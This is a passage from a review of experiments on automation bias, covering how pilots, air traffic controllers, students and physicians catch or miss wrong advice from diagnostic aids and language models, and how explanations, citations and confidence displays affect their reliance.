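Professional pilots also make both omission and commission errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), tested airline pilots for both in a simulator with modern electronic displays. In one test, a false message reported an engine fire, which the engine instruments did not support. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down, and some later remembered supporting signs that had not been there. However, a pilot might reasonably act on weak evidence of an engine fire, because ignoring a real one could be fatal, while an airliner can fly safely with one engine shut down. Pilots might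 demand more evidence before following advice to change altitude.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced air traffic controllers with an aid that detected aircraft on conflicting paths. The simulated traffic followed a proposed system called Free Flight, in which pilots and controllers would share decisions about routes. When the aid was reliable, controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When the aid made an error on a particular conflict, they were less likely to detect that conflict than when they worked without the aid.

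### One wrong diagnosis in nineteen

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a standard of adequate checking and recorded what each person looked at. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an alarm sounded and students had to identify the fault and order the right repair. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared.

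Three groups of 14 students had an aid that diagnosed each fault, and a fourth group worked without one. The aid was right 18 times over about two hours and then gave one wrong diagnosis. The researchers had told the students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. Students checked by clicking on readings, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. The researchers had worked out in advance which readings would confirm or rule out each diagnosis. Checking a simple fault took two readings, while checking the most complex also required the student to intervene in the system and watch the effect.

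| Support | Students who got the critical fault wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosis only | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and a list of actions to take | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and actions, which the aid carried out once the student confirmed | 5 of 14 |

The third version of the aid goes beyond advice because it acts after confirmation, but the aided groups' results did not differ statistically significantly. Across these groups, 24 of 42 students (57%) caught the wrong diagnosis. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 71%. Even 71% is well below the 90% needed to justify a tenfold credit for the operator, or the 99% needed for a minor rating if following the advice could have a major effect.

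On average, students in the aided groups still consulted 93.5% of the readings they needed. They saved effort mainly by dropping readings that were useful but not essential, which was sensible. They were less thorough when checks were complicated, completing 97.6% of the necessary steps for simple faults but 91.1% for the most complex. On the most complex faults, students with the most automated aid tended to skip the interventions.

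Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Students who caught the error spent noticeably longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual and seem to have looked at the readings without taking in what they meant.

A click log would have shown a full review by most of the students who were fooled. So even proof that users opened the evidence, which is more than the FDA's review criterion requires, would not show that they took it in.

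### The effect of a first failure

In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues examined how experience with the aid changes users' checking of its diagnoses. All 88 students used the most automated version, which gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. Half had already seen the aid fail once, at the start. Within each half, some received five correct diagnoses before the final wrong one and the rest received 20. The table shows how many accepted the final diagnosis.

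| Correct diagnoses beforehand | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Seeing one earlier failure reduced students' acceptance of the wrong diagnosis from about 20% to 5%. The longer run of correct advice made no significant difference. Among students who had never seen a failure, the raw acceptance rate was lower after the longer run, the opposite of what would be expected if a good record bred complacency. A few hours may be too short for that effect to appear.

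Students' trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and recovered slowly as correct diagnoses followed. They consulted 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for students who had not seen a failure, and this gap lasted for the whole session even as their trust recovered. A manufacturer that measured trust with a questionnaire could therefore misjudge how carefully people were checking. The result also gives trainers a reason to let people experience failures, although nobody in the experiment was followed for longer than a day after the first failure.

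Catching or missing one planted error changes how a person uses the system, which makes it hard to measure a catch rate for certification. Each participant can supply only one observation of a first failure, so the 299 errors needed to demonstrate a 99% catch rate would require 299 pilots. Giving 30 pilots ten planted errors each would be much cheaper, but it would mostly measure how well people check a system they already know to be faulty.

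Results also vary widely between similar experiments. In two earlier studies by Manzey's group with a similar task, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in one and 75% in the other. In the second 2012 experiment, students who had not experienced a failure did better than those in the first, perhaps because they had two practice sessions instead of one. A catch rate depends on the task, the aid and the users, so an applicant could not use one from a published experiment on another product.

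### Complacency and bias as effects of attention

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed in 2010 that complacency and most automation bias have the same cause. When several tasks compete for their attention, people shift it away from the task a machine seems to be handling well, whether that is monitoring equipment or weighing the evidence for a recommendation. The strength of the effect depends on the person, the situation and the equipment.

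This account explains why the participants in the study by Parasuraman and colleagues detected failures so well when they had nothing else to do. It also fits the findings of Manzey and colleagues, who stopped the simulation immediately after each student's final decision and asked what the student had seen. Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had not checked everything. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly recall the readings. Three reported the normal nitrogen flow that the wrong diagnosis implied, although the screen had shown a much lower flow. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and followed the aid anyway, without being able to give a clear reason.

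That last student is the only clear example in the second experiment of someone who weighed the evidence and preferred the machine. If most commission errors come from inattention, persuading users to trust the system less may help little unless they also have time to take in what they look at. The numbers are very small, though, and a student could have understood the readings and forgotten them a moment later. Forgetting is a less likely explanation, however, because only four of the 77 students who caught the error had comparable gaps in their memory.

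According to Manzey and colleagues, complacency can reinforce itself. Each correct recommendation raises trust and makes checking seem less necessary, and skipping a check usually has no bad result because the system is usually right. A wrong recommendation has the opposite effect, and a much stronger one. In their experiment, trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover from a single wrong one. A pilot who sees a wrong output once in 15 months would have their trust raised far more often than lowered.

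### When an imperfect aid is worse than none

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled experiments on imperfect diagnostic aids to find out how reliable an aid must be to help its user. Later summaries put their break-even point at about 70% or 75% reliability. Below it, people did worse with the aid than without it, yet some kept depending on it.

The first life-support experiment gives a similar result. Students without an aid misdiagnosed about 9% of faults in the middle part of the session. Students with an aid diagnosed almost every fault correctly while the aid was right, but 43% of them accepted its one wrong diagnosis. Over all 19 faults, that comes to about 0.4 errors for each aided student and 1.7 for each unaided one, so the aid was well worth having. If users always accepted 43% of wrong diagnoses, the aid would increase errors once more than about 21% (0.09 ÷ 0.43)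 of its diagnoses were wrong, which puts the break-even reliability at 79%. The actual break-even point would probably be lower, because people would check an aid more carefully if it failed that often.

Any adviser that a regulator would consider certifying should be far more reliable than the break-even point, so that point has little to do with whether a minor rating is justified. An aid can reduce total errors, yet operators can still miss its wrong advice much more often than is assumed in its severity rating.

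A single reliability figure also doesn't show which kind of error the user will encounter. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* separates two properties of an alerting system: how well it distinguishes dangerous events from harmless ones, and how much evidence it needs before it sounds an alert. Lowering the evidence threshold reduces missed events but increases false alarms, and two systems with the same percentage of correct outputs can produce quite different mixtures of these errors.

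People can also underuse a good aid. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants decided whether a signal was present, and an aid gave them its own judgment along with its certainty. Although the aid was fairly accurate, person and aid together performed poorly, close to the predictions of the least efficient models the researchers considered. Pairs of people worked together much more efficiently. The researchers interpreted this as strong disuse of the aid. An experiment that tests only how people respond to wrong advice would miss this problem.

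### From information to recommendations and actions

Many researchers expected a machine's failures to do more harm as it takes over more of a task. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They base it on a 2014 analysis, led by Onnasch, of 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree was higher if the automation did more within one of the four stages from acquiring information to carrying out an action, or if it reached a later stage.

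The analysis used rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. More automation was associated with better performance while everything worked (0.51), worse performance when the automation broke down and people had to take over (−0.34), and less awareness of what the system was doing (−0.29). In six experiments that compared automation that only provided information with automation that also chose an action, the correlations were stronger, at 0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance when people had to take over.

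The figure of −0.90 is some evidence that regulators should draw a sharp line between displaying information and recommending an action, as EASA does between AI levels 1A and 1B, but it appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, both from Manzey's laboratory in Berlin. It also measures how well people take over after the automation has gone, which is more like an announced loss of function than misleading output. In one of those two experiments, the life-support study with 56 students, more automation made it harder for students to control the plant by hand afterwards but did not make them more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis.

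Other experiments did find that wrong advice does more harm at the later stage. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice building up on the wings or tail. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended a response. Both helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and the drop was larger with the recommendations. This was mainly because pilots followed the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. A study of simulated military command decisions had a similar result. The evidence favours treating recommendations more strictly than information, but it is less uniform than the pooled correlations suggest.

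Jamieson and Skraaning have questioned whether the 2014 method can support conclusions about the effects of automation. It ranked conditions by whether their differences were statistically significant, which discards the size of each effect and treats an inconclusive difference as a tie. They also ran an experiment with professional crews in a nuclear plant simulator, using a computer system that helped operators carry out test procedures. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling failures, and their measured awareness of the situation improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model has little to offer designers of complex systems.

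Wickens and colleagues replied that the aid in this study never failed. The planted failure was a valve that did not close, and a working aid might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. They added that the awareness measure recorded whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values. The study also had no measure of routine performance and may have had too few crews to detect a difference. The operators said they felt further removed from the process with more automation.

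The objection about the valve is hard to answer, because a test of over-reliance needs wrong or missing output from the system people rely on. Still, Wickens and colleagues accept that the 2014 analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and they call whether it applies there an open question. Newer research on partly automated cars has not settled the matter. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on, and studies of workload disagreed. Because these cars partly control themselves, the results would apply only partly to advisory systems.

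### Students, short sessions and frequent failures

Most of these experiments used students, who had no career or passengers at risk. Professionals know their equipment better and may have cues that a simulation leaves out. However, airline pilots and experienced controllers also missed failures when tested. The 2014 analysis found no sign that the three experiments with experts followed a different pattern, but three are too few to show that expertise makes no difference.

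There is also some contrary evidence from professionals. *Lessons Lost*, a review of research on failure detection published by MITRE, an American research organisation, describes a 1977 experiment in which 15 professional pilots landed a simulator without being able to see the runway. The pilots missed failures only when they were flying the affected axis by hand, and they took longer to detect failures there than when the automation was flying it. The failures affected control of the aircraft, so the experiment is not a direct test of wrong advice, but it counts against any general rule that automation makes people miss failures.

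A more serious limitation is that laboratory equipment fails far more often than a certified adviser would, which probably makes the measured catch rates too high. Researchers plant frequent failures because they cannot pay people to wait for rare ones. Manzey and colleagues reduced the problem by using a single failure after a long run of correct operation, but they had warned participants that the aid could be wrong. They acknowledge that effects that take months or years to develop in real work have to develop within hours in a laboratory, and that they can't tell how this changed the strength of the effects they found.

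The errors in these experiments may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones. In the life-support simulation, the readings always clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis, and 13 of 14 unaided students identified the fault. A pilot may have only ambiguous evidence against wrong advice, which would lower the catch rate further. But a real control room may have a second operator or a separate alarm, which could raise it. Without testing the actual equipment, an analyst cannot tell which of these differences matters more.

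### Whether checking less is a mistake

It makes sense for an operator with several tasks to spend less time checking equipment that seldom fails, although the word "complacency" suggests a fault of character. If checking a recommendation takes 20 seconds and the system is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations, the operator would spend more than five and a half hours on checks, on average, for every error found. That is probably a waste of time for a system that suggests fuel-saving altitudes, but it would be time well spent for one that reads runway signs, unless the checks kept the pilot from looking out of the window.

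Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the word "complacency" for a related reason. They argue that when people do worse with a computer's help, the cause may be a complicated process of deciding under uncertainty, even though complacency often seems the natural explanation. How someone uses the advice depends on the details of each case, their own skills and the design of the system, and these can interact. For instance, a person may check the advice carefully on cases they find easy and depend on it for those they find hard, which an average measure of trust would not reveal.

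Manzey and colleagues partly answer this criticism by comparing each student's checks with those needed to prove a diagnosis right or wrong. This standard does not account for how much checking is worthwhile for someone with other work to do. A student who skipped a slow intervention to keep up with the carbon dioxide log fell short of the standard but may have made a reasonable choice. Students who opened all the readings but did not take them in are harder to defend on that basis, because they had already spent the effort.

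In certification, a severity rating that assumes pilots will reject wrong advice is equally mistaken whether they miss it through carelessness or because they have sensibly put their attention elsewhere. The remedy, however, depends on the reason. A reminder might help an operator who has become careless about checking, but one whose time is already full can only check more by doing less of something else.

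## Experiments with professionals who receive AI advice

Most experiments on complacency tested students, usually with simple automation. More recent trials give qualified people advice that comes, or that they believe comes, from a machine-learning or language model, and some of the advice is wrong. Most of this evidence comes from medicine, where doctors can judge written cases at a computer and researchers can compare their answers with an agreed diagnosis. A trial with pilots or reactor operators usually needs a simulator and participants who are hard to recruit.

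### Flawed suggestions from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional resources. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

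Physicians with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%, a gap of 18.3 percentage points after statistical adjustment. These averages include the three cases without errors, so they understate the effect of an error. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the adjusted gap in those cases was about 37 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so even that figure probably includes some physicians who never saw the errors.

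The trial had no group without advice, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none. It also had no untrained physicians. The training may have helped, but it did not prevent the errors.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes another study, which did have a baseline. In a simulated diagnostic task with 223 health professionals, wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. According to the review, correct advice raised the probability of a correct decision tenfold. This presumably refers to odds, because a probability above one in ten cannot rise tenfold.

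### Counting helpful and harmful switches

Researchers can tell over-reliance from an independent mistake by asking professionals for a decision before the advice appears and another afterwards. A change from wrong to right is a helpful switch, and a change from right to wrong is a harmful one.

Suppose a doctor judges 100 cases, first alone and then with a program that is right in 85 of them.

| Advice | Cases | Doctor right before advice | Doctor right after advice |
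|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 85 | 60 | 75 |
| Wrong | 15 | 10 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 79 |

The doctor makes 15 helpful switches and six harmful ones, so overall accuracy rises from 70% to 79%. But in the 15 cases where the advice is wrong, accuracy falls from 67% to 27%. A hospital deciding whether to buy the program would care most about overall accuracy, while an engineer rating the severity of misleading output needs the figures for the wrong-advice cases.

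Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used this design with 46 physicians who treat skin conditions. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the answer from CORA, a language-model system, with the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook, and could then change their own answer. CORA made enough errors that the researchers did not plant any. Their published counts can be used to build a table like the one above.

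| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right before advice | Physician right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| Total | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

Physicians made 110 helpful switches and 23 harmful ones. Six of the harmful switches happened when CORA was right, so they were not over-reliance. In the other 17, a physician gave up a correct answer after seeing CORA's wrong one.

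Chanda and colleagues also report two rates that cover only the cases where advice could change the result. Physicians who were initially wrong adopted CORA's correct answer 64.3% of the time, and physicians who were initially right kept their answer against CORA's wrong one 64.6% of the time. The catch rate that matters for certification covers all wrong outputs, and it is lower than the second rate. In 44 of the 92 cases with wrong advice, the physician was also wrong at first, and none of those answers became right, so physicians ended up with the right answer in only 34% of the 92 cases.

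One weakness of the design is that people who have just committed to an answer may treat advice differently from people who see it at the start. The design also gives everyone a second look at the question. Chanda and colleagues had no group that reconsidered without help, so they could not separate the effect of CORA from that of thinking again. Thinking again seems to have done little by itself, since every correction matched CORA's answer.

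### Rates with different denominators

Published over-reliance rates are hard to compare because researchers divide by different totals. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports an over-reliance rate of 27.4% (67 cases) for one kind of AI, and a rate of 52.9% (37 cases) for distrust of correct output. These figures fit totals of 245 outputs that physicians trusted and 70 that they did not. If so, 100 of the outputs were wrong and physicians trusted 67 of them. The over-reliance rate would then be 27% of trusted outputs or 67% of wrong ones. Only the second figure gives the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that physicians did not trust and would be 33% here.

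*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support for industrial tasks, lists three tests for excessive reliance:

- Users accept suggestions more often than the system is right.
- They accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones.
- They give up correct answers for wrong suggestions more often than they give up wrong answers for correct suggestions.

The dermatologists would pass the third test, because they gave up correct answers in 35% of the relevant cases and wrong answers in 64%. But a product could pass this test and still be too dangerous for a minor rating, because the test only compares users' responses to good and bad advice, not whether the remaining errors would be acceptable in a safety assessment.

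### The pair against the AI alone

Trials with doctors have mostly not found that a doctor and an AI together do better than either alone, as they would if doctors caught the AI's errors and otherwise followed its advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either GPT-4 and conventional resources or conventional resources alone. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who used only conventional resources.

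Later trials were more favourable to AI assistance. *AI Consilium* (2026), which presents a test of language models as a source of medical second opinions, summarises two of them. In a second trial by Goh's group, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In 2026, Everett and colleagues tested the AI giving either the first or the second opinion, and both arrangements improved on conventional resources. Physicians with AI did not automatically outperform the AI alone in either trial.

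*AI Consilium* reports a pooled analysis by Wang and colleagues in which clinicians with a language model outperformed clinicians without one, on average, on several measures of diagnosis. The benefit varied with the model, the study design and the type of case, and the risk of bias was substantial, including bias from unpublished studies. The analysis supports using the models as aids. It does not establish whether a clinician and a model together outperform the better of the two working alone, a harder test that would show whether people add something to an accurate system.

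The dermatology counts help explain why a physician advised by an AI can do worse than the AI alone. CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, compared with 82.6% for the assisted physicians. The physicians followed CORA too often when it was wrong, but they also rejected too many of its correct answers. Had they accepted every answer, they would have been wrong in the 31 cases where they correctly disagreed with CORA, but right in the 67 where CORA was right and their final answer was wrong.

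A much more accurate system shows the same pattern. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of AI-assisted diagnosis in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with the model's prediction on display. They corrected an earlier mistake in 477 readings and confirmed a correct diagnosis in 4,327, so about 460 ended with a wrong diagnosis. The model's prediction was wrong in only 120 of all the readings (2.3%), so it must have been right in at least 340 of those that ended wrong.

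These results do not show that hospitals should let the AI decide. Whoever writes up a case for a trial has already examined the patient and selected the relevant facts, which is often the hard part. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence comes from such written cases or structured tasks rather than live consultations. Average accuracy also gives every error the same weight. The 31 answers that the dermatologists corrected might include a missed cancer, and the 67 they changed from right to wrong might be mostly minor rashes. The pair's poor performance is still a warning for a severity assessment, because a person who often overrules an accurate system is not necessarily overruling it when it is wrong.

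### Whether experience protects

The best-known evidence on experience predates the language-model trials. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram and believed that it came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

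| Radiologists | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | Correct readings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of readers were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were incorrect, the very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still misread more than half of the mammograms. A trial that included only correct advice would have missed nearly all of the difference between the inexperienced and very experienced readers. The comparison does not include unaided readings of the same mammograms, so some of the misread ones may have been harder to read.

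*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. Both findings make sense if experience helps mainly by giving people their own answer to compare with the advice. If so, experts would lose much of that protection outside their specialty or on cases they find hard.

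A study of teaching, which carries no safety risk, suggests another limit. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public judged cases with AI suggestions that were sometimes wrong. When they saw only the AI's label, tutors answered incorrectly on 66% of the questions the AI got wrong, compared with 75.5% for the public. When the AI gave its reasoning without highlighting any text, the groups did not differ significantly.

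Experience can also make people more reluctant to accept advice, whether good or bad. In interviews for *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, experienced controllers were more hesitant than students about AI solutions to conflicts between aircraft. They worried about losing time and control, and said the algorithms did not fully capture how they balance delays across several flights.

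### Explanations and citations

Regulators often count on explanations to help users find mistakes. A second study from 2023, by Jabbour and colleagues, tested whether they do, using clinicians who judged written cases. According to *AI Consilium*, advice from systematically biased models reduced the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. *AI Consilium* also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnosis presented, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

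The dermatology study extended the question to a language model that cites its sources. Before making a final decision, physicians rated whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer.

| Situation | No passage seemed to support CORA | At least one seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopted CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

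Physicians resisted wrong advice very well when the evidence for it looked weak, but they usually gave up a correct answer when the evidence looked strong. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof even when it lacks the fact that would settle the question.

The numbers for wrong advice are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. Some may have decided that CORA was right and then read the passages generously, in which case the citations did not change their minds. The researchers told them to judge support separately from correctness, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. The researchers propose a better experiment that would pair right and wrong answers with passages that prove them, contradict them, or merely match the topic, or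 with no passages at all.

Even so, the result suggests that showing sources is not a sufficient safeguard. Every physician had the passages on screen, with relevant sentences highlighted, and had to assess them before continuing, which is more review than most clinics could enforce.

Fluent writing may also increase over-reliance, since a confident paragraph can suggest more certainty than the model's answer deserves. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but notes that the studies it identified did not test it directly. A direct test would give doctors the same wrong diagnosis in a bare list and in polished prose.

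### Decisions under time pressure

Most of these doctors had minutes to think, whereas an operator may have seconds. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) comes closer to that situation. Thirty-five clinicians trained in trauma care listened to spoken reports on 12 simulated patients and decided whether each needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each report lasted about 90 seconds, and a countdown then gave the clinicians another 30 seconds. For six of the patients, a display summarised the findings as they came in and then made recommendations. Nine of these 12 recommendations were correct and three were wrong.

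Clinicians were right in about two-thirds of decisions with this display and a little over half without any support. They reversed only two of the 31 decisions that were right when a wrong recommendation appeared. They also made little use of good advice, correcting 15 of 66 wrong decisions. In about a third of all decisions, they had moved on to the next patient before the recommendation appeared.

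People in a hurry may decide before the advice arrives, which the FDA's reasoning about time-critical software does not account for. Earlier advice could have more influence, for better or worse. Clinicians in the trial made their first choice after seeing a wrong recommendation in only 12 decisions, and half of those decisions were wrong. Clinicians' accuracy also did not detectably differ between correct and wrong recommendations, so it is unclear how much the recommendations contributed to the improvement.

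### Pilots, controllers and plant operators

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang et al., 2024) reports the most informative cockpit trial, in which 32 airline pilots, eight per group, chose where to divert in three simulated emergencies. In the third, a power cut had closed Hamburg airport, and the assistance system recommended Hanover. Hanover looked suitable, but other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert there and fill it. The system did not account for traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it used only the information displayed in its table.

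| Support | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Table of airports only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous highlighting of possible problems | 4 of 8 |
| Highlighting and recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the increase with recommendations alone was statistically significant, and with so few pilots the true share in that group could be from about 41% to 93%. The system used a hand-tuned formula rather than machine learning, although pilots would have found either hard to understand. The pilots were under no time pressure in this scenario, so haste does not explain the result. Two pilots in the recommendation group did think of the traffic, both after setting the recommendations aside and reasoning for themselves.

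Measures from medical studies do not transfer easily to diversion decisions, because a skin condition has an accepted diagnosis but several airports may be reasonable choices. The researchers therefore measured whether pilots considered an important factor, not whether they picked the right airport. The advice was sensible except for an omission, which may be harder to notice than a wrong diagnosis.

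In follow-up research described in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), pilots said they would not trust AI blindly, but they rejected the idea of reviewing every recommendation for correctness. Rating an advisory system's failures as minor may depend on pilots doing that review. Cockpit research on language models is at an even earlier stage. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) tested language-model guidance with eight pilots in a virtual-reality cockpit.

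Studies of air traffic control have larger samples but offer little evidence on wrong advice from machine learning. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. The simulations varied how closely the advice matched each controller's usual solutions and how much explanation came with it, but not whether it was correct. The closeness of the match affected whether controllers accepted the advice. Controllers could therefore accept advice from a system that learned from them because it matched their habits, including bad ones. The study did not test this, and acceptance rates alone cannot show it.

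There is even less evidence from nuclear control rooms. In 1991 researchers at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway found that a rule-based diagnostic program improved operators' diagnoses in a full-scale simulator (*Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System*). More recently, Idaho National Laboratory tried a support system in two studies with three licensed crews. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes another experiment, which used 32 graduate students in place of operators. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, observe that AI models now diagnose plant faults well, but that there has been little discussion of how to present the results to operators. None of this work provides a figure for how often operators catch wrong machine-learning advice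 that would be usable in a plant's safety case. Using a figure from dermatologists instead would be hard to justify, because reactor operators work in crews, follow written procedures and watch a process that changes while they decide.

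## Experiments on ways to reduce over-reliance

Regulators accept explanations, training, warnings and a second person as safeguards against over-reliance. Experiments on these safeguards need to include both right and wrong advice and report the results for each separately. Otherwise, a safeguard that just makes people reject more advice, right or wrong, could seem to work.

### Explanations and the effort of checking them

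The FDA's review criterion and EASA's human factors objectives both rely on explanations to help users judge advice. Some aviation researchers also want explanations to make users more willing to accept advice. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) argues that no amount of theory will let pilots follow an AI system's reasoning without an explanation, and that pilots who do not trust a system will reject its advice. But an explanation that increases trust could lead pilots to accept more bad advice as well as more good advice.

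*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments in which 1,626 people recruited online judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review.

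On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks, even when experts wrote them. When the AI was wrong, explanations made people less accurate on beer reviews and logic questions, but about 5% more accurate on book reviews. The researchers suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes about books for themselves and learned to rely on it less.

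Explanations reduced over-reliance in some of the five experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). The 731 online participants looked for the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI, which was wrong in one maze out of five. The explanation was a highlighted path to the AI's chosen exit.

Showing people the path reduced how often they accepted a wrong exit in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but made no difference in mazes of 10 by 10 squares. Written directions such as "left, left, up" did not help, because following them took too much effort. Over-reliance was lowest when the display made it obvious that the path crossed a wall, although only 31 people saw those versions. People also relied less on wrong answers when accuracy earned them more money.

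Vasconcelos and colleagues reconcile these results with earlier ones by comparing the effort of checking an explanation with the effort of doing the task. If the two are similar, people have little reason to check. For example, someone checking whether the highlighted words represent a beer review fairly still has to read the review. Tracing a path through a large maze, however, is far easier than solving it, and if the path crosses a wall, the answer must be wrong.

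An advisory system for air traffic control could offer a similar check by drawing the predicted paths of two aircraft, so that the controller can see whether a recommended turn separates them. The drawing would not reveal a wrong radar position, because the error would affect both the drawing and the recommendation. The most effective maze explanations are also of limited use in certified equipment, because software that can detect that its own route crosses a wall could withhold the answer, so the user would not need to find the mistake.

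Citations can mislead users who rely on them as an easy check. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the physicians rating it thought a citation supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. It was therefore reasonable for physicians to use citations as a guide, but doing so left them poorly protected against the 7% of apparently supported answers that were wrong.

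Other recent results are mixed. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and colleagues, 2025) had 4,302 online workers classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and explanations improved their performance. However, average performance can improve without people catching more of the AI's errors. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, a heatmap showing where the AI had focused made participants less accurate. Their accuracy rose again when they saw the AI's diagnosis and its percentage confidence.

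### Displayed confidence and withheld advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct recent trial of a confidence display with professionals. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings.

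Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, the gain would be about 15 points in each of them. The trial tested the cues together, so it cannot show which one helped.

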